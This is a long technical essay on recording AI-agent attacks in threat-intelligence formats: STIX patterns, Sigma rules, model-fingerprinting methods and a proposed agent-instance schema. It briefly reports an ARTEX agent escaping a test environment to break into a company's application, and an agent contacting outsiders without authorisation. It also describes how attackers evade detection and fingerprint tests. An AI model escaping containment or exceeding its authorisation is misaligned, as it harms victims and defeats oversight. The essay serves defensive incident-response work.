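Scanning companies find consoles by connecting to public addresses and comparing the replies with known features of the software. Censys scans from several places on the internet, looking for more than 200 protocols across about 65,000 ports, the numbered entry points on each machine (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, *Censys*, 2025). The features can be as simple as the header `Server: AdaptixC2`, which the attack framework described in Censys' *AdaptixC2* adds to its replies by default. Censys found the framework on 236 machines in June 2026, all with default or nearly default settings. It could easily have missed an operator who had changed the header and certificate.

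Counts can also be too high because researchers and security companies run decoy servers that imitate many kinds of software at once. *awesome censys queries*, a public collection of searches, suggests excluding machines with 100 or more services for this reason. The 650 machines with identical set-ups might belong to one operator, or to many customers of a company that installs ARTEX for them.

A console is also weak evidence of a crime. Censys's Silas Cutler told TechCrunch that some consoles may belong to authorised testers, according to UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*. WorkOS, a developer software company, started testing its own systems with ARTEX after an ARTEX agent broke into one of its sales applications. A security researcher was running that agent, and it had escaped from a test environment, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool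 to attacker staple in three months* (2026). A feed that labelled every ARTEX console "attacker" would have mislabelled WorkOS and misrepresented the researcher's intentions.

Software with ordinary uses needs even more caution. Censys found about 294,000 public addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. That is about 200 times Censys's count of ARTEX machines. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives 42,900 addresses for OpenClaw panels alone. Most of those panels presumably belong to people who set up a personal assistant badly.

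Other software on the same machine strengthens the evidence. Censys found at least one other tool that it classes as a threat on 155 of the 1,465 ARTEX machines. It found CyberStrikeAI on 70, and gateway or reseller software for AI models on 43. A professional tester might well run two attack frameworks, but reselling access to models from the same machine would be harder to explain, and the owner's customers would be worth identifying.

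### When the address and user agent keep changing

Microsoft observed that attackers using ARTEX can vary the source address and the *user agent* (the text in which a web client names its software and version), particularly to get past simple detection rules. An indicator that contains only one address or one user agent may therefore stop working in the middle of an attack. The hospital can still search last week's logs for the address to find out whether the agent visited.

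Changing addresses also weakens a common defence that Microsoft recommends, limiting how many requests one client can make in a short time. An attacker who spread Storm-0940's peak of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute over 300 addresses would make fewer than ten a minute from each, which might not exceed such a limit.

Longer lists of addresses have their own drawbacks. Cyber Security 360's *Check Point sotto attacco* describes an intrusion campaign against at least 22 organisations. The monitoring company GreyNoise traced the campaign to 99 addresses, all of which belonged either to ExpressVPN, a commercial privacy service, or to Check Point devices that the attacker had taken over. A hospital that blocked all 99 would have shut out ordinary VPN customers and some of the other victims, and the attacker could have switched to another VPN server.

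But frequent changes can also expose an attacker. In the attacks on Ivanti's software, the main address used more than 300 user agents, supposedly from several browsers and operating systems, while attacking four unrelated products. GreyNoise took this as a sign of automation, though it had no evidence of an AI agent. It could see the variety because it collects data from many sensors. A single hospital might have received three of the visits and noticed nothing odd, so a pooled record would have been more useful than any one victim's log.

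Some parts of an operation also change less often than its addresses. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes malware, again not an agent, that reads a poem on GitHub to find its control server. It takes four words from fixed places in the poem and looks up a number for each, and the four numbers form an internet address. The attacker edited the poem 11 times, each time moving victims to a new server, but never changed the decoding method. Defenders who knew the method could read each new address as soon as the infected machines could. In STIX, the poem's location would fit in a URL object and each decoded address in an address object, but the decoding method would have to go in a description or an attached file.

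### A pattern for a server that moves

The later activity that Unit 42 links to the Mexican breach shows how a combination of features can help connect intrusions when servers and certificates change. In February 2026 the attackers had a certificate for a domain name that began with `m-doxa-`. By April they were using a different server, with a new certificate for five names in the same style, and in June they replaced the certificate again. The second server also ran NextChat, an open-source web page for talking to AI models, during the April and June intrusions.

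A block list from March would have contained the first server's address and missed the second. This illustrative pattern looks for the naming style and the chat software instead:

```
([x509-certificate:x509_v3_extensions.subject_alternative_name
    LIKE '%m-doxa-%']
  AND
 [software:name = 'NextChat'])
WITHIN 604800 SECONDS
```

The first condition matches any certificate for a name that contains `m-doxa-`, the second matches a record of NextChat, and the time limit is a week. The hospital could not use the pattern at its firewall because the attackers' chat page doesn't appear in traffic to the hospital. The pattern is meant for an internet scanning company or a hosting company that checks its own machines.

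The pattern would have matched the second server in April and again in June without an update. The certificate condition alone would have matched the first server too, so adding NextChat makes a false alarm less likely but may exclude a true match. The extra condition matters most when the features are common. For example, NextChat was on port 3000, but many copies of Gotenberg, a harmless document converter, also use that port because it is the default.

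Attackers who read the pattern could choose new names the same day, because names are as easy to change as the addresses at the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain. But to escape a pattern based on how they set up certificates, their chat software and their choice of hosting company, they would have to notice and change several habits.

Like the earlier pattern for the bank's malware, this one could match observations from two different machines. A scanner avoids this if it tests each machine's records separately, but STIX has no way to require separate testing. STIX patterns can only compare a property with a fixed value, so a producer can't write "the same address as in the first observation".

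### What STIX patterns leave out

A STIX pattern can set a crude rate threshold. Adding `REPEATS 2900 TIMES WITHIN 60 SECONDS` after a description of a sign-in attempt would match Storm-0940's peak rate. It would also match the busiest minute of the morning at a large company, because the count includes everyone's attempts. The pattern can't count attempts separately for each source or count distinct values, such as the number of different user agents at one address.

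It also can't express the following:

- A change from normal, such as ten times the usual traffic for a Sunday night. The pattern has no access to past Sundays.
- The regularity of requests, such as a pause of almost exactly four seconds between them.
- Similarity, such as a sequence of commands that mostly resembles one from an earlier attack.
- The absence of something, such as a visitor who submits a login form without ever loading the page that contains it.

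Weighted evidence is also hard to express in STIX. An analyst might want an alert when a server has any five of ten suspicious features, but STIX could express this only by listing all 252 possible groups of five.

*Sigma*, an open format for writing detection rules about log entries, covers some of these gaps. Software translates a Sigma rule into the search language of whichever log system the receiver has. Its *correlation rules* can count events separately for each user or address, count different values, and require several kinds of event to occur close together. This one looks for an address that uses at least 20 user agents in a day, with `web_request` standing for a separate rule that selects the log entries:

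```yaml
title: One address with many user agents
correlation:
  type: value_count
  rules:
    - web_request
  group-by:
    - c-ip
  timespan: 1d
  condition:
    field: cs-user-agent
    gte: 20
```

A university whose students share one public address would set off this rule every day, so the hospital would probably have to exclude some addresses or raise the threshold. An attacker who changed both the address and the user agent would avoid the rule, but the hospital could group by JA4 code instead if its logs include it. If a client claims to be Chrome in one request and Safari in the next but sends the same Go greeting each time, at least one of those claims is probably false. Some tools can also imitate a browser's greeting, so this check is less reliable against careful attackers.

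As with Snort and YARA rules, the bank can put a Sigma rule inside a STIX indicator, with `pattern_type` set to `sigma`. It should send any useful addresses or hashes in a separate indicator for receivers that can't run the rule.

An ATT&CK analytic also explains which log entries to compare and why. It lists the settings that each organisation should choose for itself, such as the length of the time window. For password spraying, an analytic can describe many failed sign-ins across many accounts and let the receiver set the threshold. This suits behaviour that varies between networks better than a fixed threshold in a feed does. However, someone at the hospital has to turn the analytic into a working rule and test it on the hospital's own logs.

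None of these formats gives the hospital a baseline. If the bank's normal rate is 40 sign-ins a minute and the hospital's is 400, a shared threshold will suit at most one of them. The bank could share a model trained to recognise unusual traffic, but its definition of "unusual" would be based on the bank's data. It would be more practical for the bank to share a description of the behaviour, the measured rate and the measurement period. An extension to STIX's observed-data object could hold these, and the hospital could compare the rate with its own.

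### Agents that sign their requests

All the traces so far are things that an agent's operator might hide or leave behind by accident. An operator can also identify an agent deliberately. *Web Bot Auth*, a scheme that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force took up in 2025, does this with digital signatures:

1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key on its own website.
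2. The agent uses the private key to sign part of each web request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. It adds a header showing where to find the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Any program can copy a user agent string, but it can't produce a valid signature without the private key. If the hospital's website gets a signed request from a travel company's booking agent, the hospital can be fairly sure which company to contact if the agent misbehaves. This would also help with control incidents, because a victim could reach the operator quickly instead of waiting for the operator to discover what its agent had done.

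The signature only shows that the signer has the key. An agent following a malicious prompt injection would keep signing its requests, and a thief who copied the key could sign anything. The signature also doesn't identify the model or show what the operator asked the agent to do.

Attackers have no reason to sign their requests. A law-abiding operator's agent may also send unsigned requests if it writes its own script or runs a command-line tool instead of using the browser its operator provided. Unsigned requests are therefore normal, and a site that treated them all as hostile would block most people and software on the web.

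STIX's HTTP extension can store the signature headers with the rest of the request, but it has no field for whether the signature was valid. A new extension could add one with the values `valid`, `invalid` and `not-checked`, along with fields for the time of the check and the public key used. Storing the key would let others repeat the check even if the operator later replaces it.

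## Recording which model an agent runs on

Even a signed request leaves open which model an agent runs on. How well anyone can identify the model depends mostly on how much access they have to it:

| Evidence | Access needed | After fine-tuning | After quantisation | With a new system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight files | the files | no match | no match | no effect |
| Similarity of weights or internal activity | both models' weights | usually works | usually works | no effect |
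| Answers to chosen questions | a way to send prompts | often works | depends on the method | small loss at best |
| Observed text or actions | a log of what the agent did | little tested | little tested | large loss without retraining |

*Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on new material. *Quantisation* stores the weights as less precise numbers, so the model needs less memory. The *system prompt* is the standing instruction that a harness gives the model before any task.

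### Hashes of the weight files

If investigators seize a machine with a model on it, they can hash each weight file and compare the results with those for published models. Hugging Face displays SHA-256 hashes for the large files it hosts, so anyone can compile a list for models whose weights are public. A match almost certainly means the files are identical, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Large models often come in dozens of files, so the record needs either every file's hash or one hash computed from a sorted list of them.

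If a model file's hash doesn't match a known model's, that is little evidence that the file comes from a different model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and quantisation changes how the file stores them, so both change the hash, as does converting the file to another format. Quantising the same model with different settings also produces different hashes.

The record should also include the hash of any *adapter*, a small separate file of changes that software applies when it loads a model. An adapter can enable a model to write malware while the model's main files still match the published ones.

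Hashes are no help when an ARTEX operator uses a provider's online model, because the attacker's machine then has no weights to hash.

### Comparing weights and internal activity

A fine-tuned model's weights remain much like those of its base model, so someone with both sets can measure how similar they are. HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early method of this kind. It treats a model's weights as one long vector and relies on the fact that the vector's direction hardly changes after pretraining.

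A thief could defeat a direct comparison by reordering the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged. Suppose one tiny part of a model multiplies the list (1, 2) by the list (3, 4). Reversing both lists gives the same total:

```
1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11
2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11
```

HuRef therefore compares combinations of weights that stay the same after reordering, as the total of 11 does here. It converts them into an image that people can compare by eye. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, HuRef then verifies the fingerprint with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. An AI company could use this to claim ownership of a stolen model without publishing its own weights.

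Methods based on weights rarely confuse unrelated models. But Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that these methods can miss a real relationship if someone has trained the copy much further or removed parts of its structure.

*REEF* (2024) instead compares what happens inside the two models when they read the same text. The procedure goes roughly like this:

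1. Give both models the same 200 questions.
2. For each question, record the numbers that a chosen layer of the model produces. There may be several thousand of them.
3. For each model, make a 200 × 200 table showing how similar its numbers are for every pair of questions.
4. Compare the two tables, which gives a score from 0 to 1.

The method works on models of different sizes because both tables are 200 × 200 whatever the size of the layer. Reordering the numbers inside a layer doesn't change the tables.

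However, the score can be badly inflated. Tang and colleagues applied the same calculation to two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, and got 0.976. When there are far more numbers per question than questions, any two questions look almost unrelated, so both tables consist mainly of each question's similarity to itself. A standard correction lowered the score to 0.001.

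Even after the score was corrected, seven models with no known derivation from one another scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Under REEF, only scores below 0.5 indicate that models are unrelated. The average fell to 0.46 when random weights replaced the trained ones, which suggests that models become similar because they train on similar data. In a test of 14 models, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored 0.685 against an older Qwen2.5 model and only 0.674 against its own fine-tuned version. The two Qwen models may well share training data, which makes them slightly weaker evidence against REEF. But models from two different companies, Meta's Llama and Mistral's model, scored 0.774 against each other.

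Tang and colleagues propose comparing how the numbers change from one layer to the next. They report that this distinguishes model families and still works after fine-tuning, quantisation and several other changes, but these results come from their own tests.

Normally, only the company that trained a closed model has the weights to compare. A hospital that recovered a stolen copy would have to ask each likely owner to run the test.

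### Putting questions to the model

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it, but its answer may well be wrong. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a false identity. For example, one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models identified itself as GPT-4.

LLMmap is a tool that identifies a model by asking it eight questions, chosen because answers differ between models but are consistent for any one model. Some are about the model's training, because even an invented answer can be distinctive. A small neural network then compares the answers with those of known models. In a test with 42 model versions and system prompts that were not in the tool's training data, it chose correctly 95% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only the first three questions. It did worst on a Llama 3 model, which it confused with another company's fine-tuned version of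 that model.

A user can add a new model without retraining the network by storing a sample of the model's answers and looking for the closest match later. This method was about 81% accurate on models that were not in the network's training data. That figure probably better indicates how a shared tool would perform, since developers release models faster than anyone could retrain the tool.

Finding a fine-tuned model's parent seems harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) retested LLMmap on 22 suspect models and found that it ranked the true parent first for only five and in the top three for 11. LLMmap's developers built it for a slightly different task, recognising particular versions.

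*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether a suspect model was derived from a particular parent model. The test sends both models the same short random texts and counts how often they predict the same next token. It then repeats this with *control models* to measure how much agreement to expect from models in general.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 520 of 1,000 texts and with the closest control on 380. The difference is 0.14, and its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is

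```
√(0.52 × 0.48 / 1000 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 1000) ≈ 0.022
```

The gap is more than six times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. It is still unclear whether the two models agree because one came from the other or because they learned from similar data.

On two collections totalling more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. With more texts, it found more relationships but also reported more false ones, because it began to detect weaker similarities that had other causes. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real in the more varied collection. The largest models tested had 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than leading models, so these results may not hold for the models that attackers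 use.

These tests also assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026), another test for parent models, explicitly assumes that neither the suspect model nor its interface detects the test questions or alters the answers. That may be reasonable in a licensing dispute, but an attacker could easily add a filter that does this once the questions are public.

It is also unclear how the hospital would question an attacker's agent. The hospital might plant questions on a decoy page for the agent to read, but the agent's harness could discard the answers or never send them back. Investigators who had seized a working console could question the agent directly.

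### Secret marks from the developer

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it, before release, to give a secret answer to a secret question. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a well-known version of this method. If a suspect model gives that answer when asked the question, it is probably a copy or descendant of the marked one.

Such marks seem to survive later changes to the model. *CTCC* (2025) found that three methods, including Instructional Fingerprinting, worked almost as well after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits per weight. Another method, which looks for revealing questions without changing the model, got noticeably worse at 4 bits. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its own marks survived fine-tuning on general instructions and medical conversations.

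*ImF* (2025) criticizes many marking schemes because the secret answer has little to do with the question. The exchange looks unnatural, so someone screening the model's conversations might notice it.

The developer should keep a secret question private, like an API key, because publishing it in a feed would let attackers block it. The developer should run the test itself and share only the result, though the hospital then can't check that result independently.

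### Models inside coding agents

A harness makes it harder to tell which model an agent runs on because it shapes what the model sees and does. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to identify models from how they worked as coding agents. They gave each agent small programming jobs designed to reveal its habits. In one job, the instructions required lower-case text but a test supplied with the code required the original capitals, so the agent had to choose between them. Other jobs showed whether an agent checked its work and how it recovered from a temporary failure.

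The models' habits differed visibly. On one task, a DeepSeek model inspected the file, edited it and replied, while a Kimi model reread the edited file before finishing. A MiniMax model also looked at related code and ran the tests.

With 24 models and three harnesses, the method named the right model in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. LLMmap managed only 45% to 57% on the same models. The high figures come from a *closed-set* test, in which the right answer is always on the list of candidates. An *open-set* test also includes models that are not on the list, for which the right answer is "unknown":

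| Harness | Listed models named correctly | Unlisted models wrongly given a name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 76% | 15% |
| OpenHands | 71% | 12% |
| mini-swe-agent | 73% | 12% |

Under the same conditions, LLMmap named a model for at least 90% of the samples from unlisted models. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because Wang and colleagues trained its "unknown" detector on examples of unlisted models but did not do the same for LLMmap. The final test also included only four unlisted models, all from families that the list covered.

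The researchers designed the method for customers who suspect that a provider is secretly replacing the model they pay for with another. These customers control the harness and can run the six test jobs whenever they like. The hospital controls neither the attacker's harness nor its tasks. Nobody has yet tested the method on an unknown harness or on an agent that uses several models, as ARTEX could if its operator gave the planner and the workers different ones.

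### Watching without asking

The hospital usually has a log of what the agent did. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a log is enough to identify the model. They had 14 models do research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, and recorded their clicks, scrolling, key presses and pauses with a small script in the pages.

The F1 score measures the classifier's accuracy by combining the share of a model's sessions it found with the share of its guesses for that model that were right. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would score about 7. The best-identified model scored 96 on one set of tasks, but the average across all 14 models was between 73 and 79.

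The result depended heavily on conditions that an attacker controls:

| Change | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Same harness, same kind of task | 73 to 79 |
| Another kind of task on the same site | 41 to 56 |
| Another site | 26 to 30 |
| Another harness (six models) | 10 to 21 |

With six models, random guessing would score about 17, so a classifier trained on one harness was useless on the other. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74 and 81. Prescribing a fixed browsing procedure in the prompt cut the score on one shopping task from 92 to 44, and retraining on sessions with the new prompt restored it. Random delays had a similar effect.

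These remedies need labelled examples from the harness the agent uses. Someone would have to run each likely model in ARTEX and record the results, and some of ARTEX's 130 or more variants might need separate recordings. Lugoloobi and colleagues also assumed the website already knew the visitor was an agent, and studied shopping and research, not attacks.

Short visits provide less evidence. The classifier's average score was 27 after ten recorded events and 72 after 100. Recognising an unlisted model was even harder, and for one model the classifier did worse than random guessing on three of the four sets of tasks.

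Text that the agent leaves behind may also help identify its model, because model families differ in vocabulary and grammar. But the bank's false invoice would be a very short sample, and a person may have edited it.

### When most positives are wrong

Suppose the hospital has a test for one particular model. It detects 95% of the sessions that use the model and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one session in 1,000 uses the model, then out of 100,000 sessions:

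| | Uses the model | Doesn't use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A flag is right in 95 of 5,090 cases, or about 1.9%, so a feed that published every flag would be wrong about 98% of the time. The test is still informative, because a flagged session is about 19 times as likely as an average session to use the model.

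Now suppose the hospital uses the same test only on sessions it already knows came from ARTEX, and half of those use the model. Out of 1,000 such sessions, the test correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 25, so 95% of the flags are correct. The hospital should therefore use other evidence to find suspicious sessions first, and then check which model they used.

Repeating the test may not help much, because a test that mistakes a particular Qwen model for a DeepSeek model will probably make the same mistake again. A second test based on different evidence would be more useful.

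### One model, many agents

Knowing for certain which model an agent runs on does little to identify who is running it. The DeepSeek Flash family dominates attacker-run copies of ARTEX. If half of 1,000 attackers used the same DeepSeek Flash model, identifying it would still leave 500 suspects, along with all the law-abiding companies that use it for customer service or programming.

A change of model doesn't necessarily mean a different agent, since an ARTEX operator could switch models mid-attack and keep the same memory and targets.

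Recording that an agent runs on a DeepSeek model may not identify a company to contact, because DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models and other companies can host them. A model's name is more useful when only its developer serves the model, since the developer may be able to find and close the account. The address of the model service may be more useful than the model's name for tracing an account. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI has asked victims for "LLM and AI infrastructure indicators".

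### What a bill of materials can't show

Law-abiding organisations already have formats for describing models. A *software bill of materials* lists the components in a product. Its two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added a profile for AI in 2024.

If the hospital's scheduling assistant came with such a document, the hospital could quickly find out whether it used a model with a newly discovered flaw. An attacker won't publish one, and an outside observer can fill in very little of it:

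| Information | Developer's bill of materials | Outside observer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | stated | a guess from behaviour |
| File hashes | can be included | only with the files |
| Parent model | can be included | inferred from similarity |
| Training data | can be included | almost never known |
| Intended uses and limits | can be included | not visible |
| Model that handled yesterday's requests | not covered | some evidence |

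The last row matters even when developers are honest, because a bill of materials describes the product as its maker supplied it. A provider or reseller could later substitute a cheaper model without telling anyone.

Both formats do have features that a threat record could borrow. CycloneDX lets a producer record the technique it used to identify a component and its confidence in the result, from 0 to 1. SPDX lets a producer answer "yes", "no" or "no assertion" to whether an AI system can act without human involvement. "No assertion" means the producer makes no claim either way, which is often the honest answer for someone who has seen only network logs.

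### The fields of a model record

A model's name is almost useless to a receiver without the method used to identify the model. "DeepSeek Flash" could come from a matching file hash, a guess based on 30 clicks or the agent's own claim. STIX's malware-analysis object is a partial precedent, since it records the product that examined a file, the product's version and a result that can be "unknown".

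A producer could put the model evidence in a standard STIX note attached to the observed session. Here is an invented example, without the properties that every STIX object needs:

```json
{ "type": "note", "id": "note--1",
  "content": "Model not identified. Closest match: Model A.",
  "object_refs": ["observed-data--4"],
  "confidence": 30,
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--9": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
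      "result": "unknown",
      "closest_candidate": "Model A, October 2026 version",
      "self_reported_model": "Model B",
      "evidence_type": "observed-actions",
      "method": "example-classifier",
      "method_version": "2.3",
      "candidate_set": "list-14, 1 November 2026",
      "harness_in_training": "Browser Use",
      "score": 0.41,
      "acceptance_threshold": 0.60,
      "detection_rate": 0.95,
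      "false_alarm_rate": 0.05,
      "error_rates_from": "shopping tasks, 14 models" } } }
```

A receiver that doesn't support the extension can still display the sentence in `content`. The `candidate_set` field should point to a full list of models, because a classifier can only identify models in its candidate set. In the browser study, the average score fell from about 97 with two candidates to between 74 and 78 with 14. The error rates should include a description of the test they came from, since a rate measured on shopping tasks may be quite wrong for an intrusion.

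The `result` field needs "unknown" as a normal value. If the format required a name, producers would enter the closest candidate, and every new model would appear in the feed as an old one. Omitting the field wouldn't work either, because the receiver couldn't tell whether the test had found no match or nobody had run it.

Software shouldn't copy the score into STIX's `confidence` property. Wang and colleagues warn that their scores show which candidate fits best and are not calibrated probabilities. Even a calibrated score depends on how common the model was in the test data. In the one-in-1,000 example, the right confidence for a positive result would be 2, however high the score.

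The producer should also keep the session log, if privacy rules allow, so that it can rerun the test when someone adds a newly released model to the candidate set. It may then be able to replace "unknown" with a name.

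## One record for an agent and its copies

After tracing an attack, the hospital may know which wallet paid for the server, which harness ran there and perhaps which model the harness used. STIX can record most of these facts, sometimes with an extension. But it has no object for the agent, so the record can't show that one attacker used that wallet, harness and model together.

More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Their recommendations included common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also discussed why isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services. A record tied to one machine might also miss what the agent does on those services.

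### Trying the existing objects

Suppose the agent that attacked the hospital on 12 October used ARTEX as its harness and a publicly available model. In STIX, a *threat actor* is a person, group or organisation that appears to have malicious intent. This category suits someone who starts ARTEX to rob the hospital, but it doesn't suit the intrusion into Hugging Face, because naming OpenAI would accuse the company of an attack it hadn't ordered, and naming the agents would treat software as a person or group. STIX also has no standard way to show that one threat actor is a copy of another.

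An *intrusion set* covers activity attributed to a single organisation, even if that organisation hasn't been identified. If a second criminal copied the agent and used it for other attacks, one intrusion set would wrongly group the two criminals as one organisation, and two sets would hide the agents' common origin. An intrusion set can also cover many years of attacks, so it wouldn't show whether they involved one agent or 50.

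*Malware* has the best features for tracking copies. A producer can mark a record as a family or a single instance, and can link one instance to another with `variant-of`. However, malware is by definition malicious code, and the hospital's own scheduling assistant might use the same model as the attacker. A security product that received a malware record for the model might delete the model. OASIS also requires all samples of a malware instance to contain the same data, so an "instance" is a particular file, not a particular run of it. Two agents that started from the same files but have since stolen different passwords would be one malware instance.

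*Tool* is for legitimate software that attackers use, so it fits ARTEX well. But if 40 copies of ARTEX attacked the hospital, all 40 would share one *tool* record.

*Identity* can describe a person, an organisation or a computer system, so the hospital could use it to name the agent without accusing anyone. Its other properties, such as industry and contact details, are better suited to people and organisations. None of them records the agent's model or whether it is still running. Producers also use identities for victims, attackers and sources of information, so an identity called "Agent 1" wouldn't show which of these the agent was.

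*Infrastructure* would describe the agent by the servers it runs on. If the agent moved, the hospital would have to add the new server to the old object or create a second one, and neither would show that the agent had moved. A server running 20 agents would still be one object.

Most of these objects describe some part of the case correctly, so a record can use several of them. Only the running copy of the agent needs a new object. OASIS members chose a similar structure for incidents. The first version of their draft extension put an incident's events, impacts and tasks inside the incident object. The *Incident Extension Suite* (2024) made them separate objects because the earlier structure couldn't represent complex incidents accurately.

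### A candidate schema

The schema below is invented for illustration, and no standards body has proposed or tested it. It adds one object type, `agent-instance`, and uses a wallet type from a separate extension.

| Part of the case | STIX object | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `software`, linked to `file` objects for any weight files | core |
| Harness | `tool` | core |
| Agent instance | `agent-instance` | extension |
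| Operator | `identity`, or `threat-actor` if there is evidence of malicious intent | core |
| Rented server | `infrastructure` | core |
| Wallet | `wallet` | extension |

Recording the model as a software object does not imply that it is malicious. The object's identifier is computed from properties such as name, vendor and version, so receivers can also match records of the same model from different producers. The agent instance gets a random identifier because many agents can share a model. The agent is recorded as a domain object because analysts have to infer that it exists and may need to correct the record.

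| Relationship | What it connects | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| `runs-on` | agent instance to model | extension |
| `uses` | agent instance to harness | core term, new source |
| `hosts` | server to agent instance | core term, new target |
| `communicates-with` | agent instance to an address or another instance | core term, new source |
| `funded-by` | agent instance to wallet | extension |
| `operated-by` | agent instance to operator | extension |
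| `same-operator-as` | two agent instances whose operator is unknown | extension |
| `copied-from` | later agent instance to earlier one | extension |
| `duplicate-of` | two records of one agent instance | core |

The extension should define its new relationship names so that everyone uses them the same way. Direction is especially easy to get wrong. For example, OASIS defines the core STIX relationship `derived-from` to mean that the information in the target is based on the source, but most English speakers would read "A derived from B" to mean that A, the source, is based on B.

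`derived-from` would be the wrong choice for copied agents because it shows only that someone reworked a record.

The remaining details are properties:

| Property | Where it belongs | Values | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `autonomy_allowed` | agent instance | `step-approved`, `goal-directed`, `self-directed`, `unknown` | extension |
| `autonomy_observed` | agent instance | the same | extension |
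| `operator_status` | agent instance | `identified`, `unknown`, `none-found` | extension |
| `run_status`, `run_status_at` | agent instance | `running`, `stopped` or `unknown`, and a time | extension |
| `instructed_by` | event | `operator`, `adversary`, `nobody`, `unknown` | extension |
| `evidence_source` | relationship | `victim-log`, `hosting-record`, `operator-log`, `agent-statement` | extension |
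| `confidence` | agent instance, event or relationship | 0 to 100 | core |

The two autonomy properties follow *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that incident reports include both an agent's actual autonomy and its potential autonomy. For example, the hospital's scheduling assistant might have permission to send emails by itself, even though a nurse happened to approve every email it sent that day. These properties can only summarise a period, so they don't replace a `decided_by` field on each step of an Attack Flow.

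`operator_status` is necessary because a missing `operated-by` relationship could mean either that nobody has looked for an operator or that investigators looked and found none. Even `none-found` does not show that there is no operator.

An agent can follow its operator's instructions in one action and exceed them in the next, so `instructed_by` describes an action and belongs on the event object from the draft incident extension. OASIS defines an event as activity that is harmful or that someone will investigate as possibly harmful. An event need not involve an attacker, so the object can also record control incidents that involve no hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives one of the agencies' examples, an agent that contacts outsiders without authorisation.

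Separate values for `operator` and `adversary` let a receiver apply the agencies' definition, which counts an action as instructed in both cases, or a different one. The draft lets a producer record an identity, malware or a tool as having performed an event, and an agent instance would be a fourth option. An incident's `attributed-to` relationship can still point only to an intrusion set or a threat actor, so the producer should leave it out for a control incident.

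An agent's own statements, such as the working notes that reached Amazon's decoys, should have a separate evidence value. A security executive writing in TechRadar about the NIST guidance advises defenders to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence.

Producers should not use STIX's `revoked` property to show that an agent has stopped. If the hospital revoked its record of an agent after someone shut the agent down, recipients might conclude that the agent had never existed.

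For receivers that ignore the extension, the hospital can add a standard `hosts` relationship from the server to ARTEX and an ordinary indicator for the server's address.

### How agent IDs and incident schemas differ

A company that runs agents for its customers wouldn't have to infer most of this. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that such companies give every instance an ID in the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The first part is the same for every instance of a system, and the second is unique to each instance. The ID would also contain or link to *attributes*, such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

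In one of their scenarios, a user's agent starts several sub-agents with different AI providers and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. Police can then follow the ancestor links back to the first agent and the user behind it.

Ordinary logins are less helpful for this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an OAuth token, a temporary permission to use an online service, can't link an agent's activity across services or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

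However, an attacker who runs ARTEX on a rented server has no provider to assign an ID. Chan and colleagues leave agents that users run themselves to future work, and they warn that an attacker could use someone else's ID for its own agents. If an agent presents an ID to the hospital, the record should list it as a claim. A property such as `declared_id` could hold the ID, and a second property could show whether anyone had verified it.

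The two schemes also use different units. For Chan and colleagues, an instance is roughly one chat session, defined as a context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and the user who started it. An ARTEX run with one planner and eight workers might therefore be nine instances, or ten if the whole run also has an ID. In the schema above, it is one agent instance because the harness coordinates the planner and workers as a single system. Either choice is reasonable, but if a feed mixed the two, nobody could use it to count agents.

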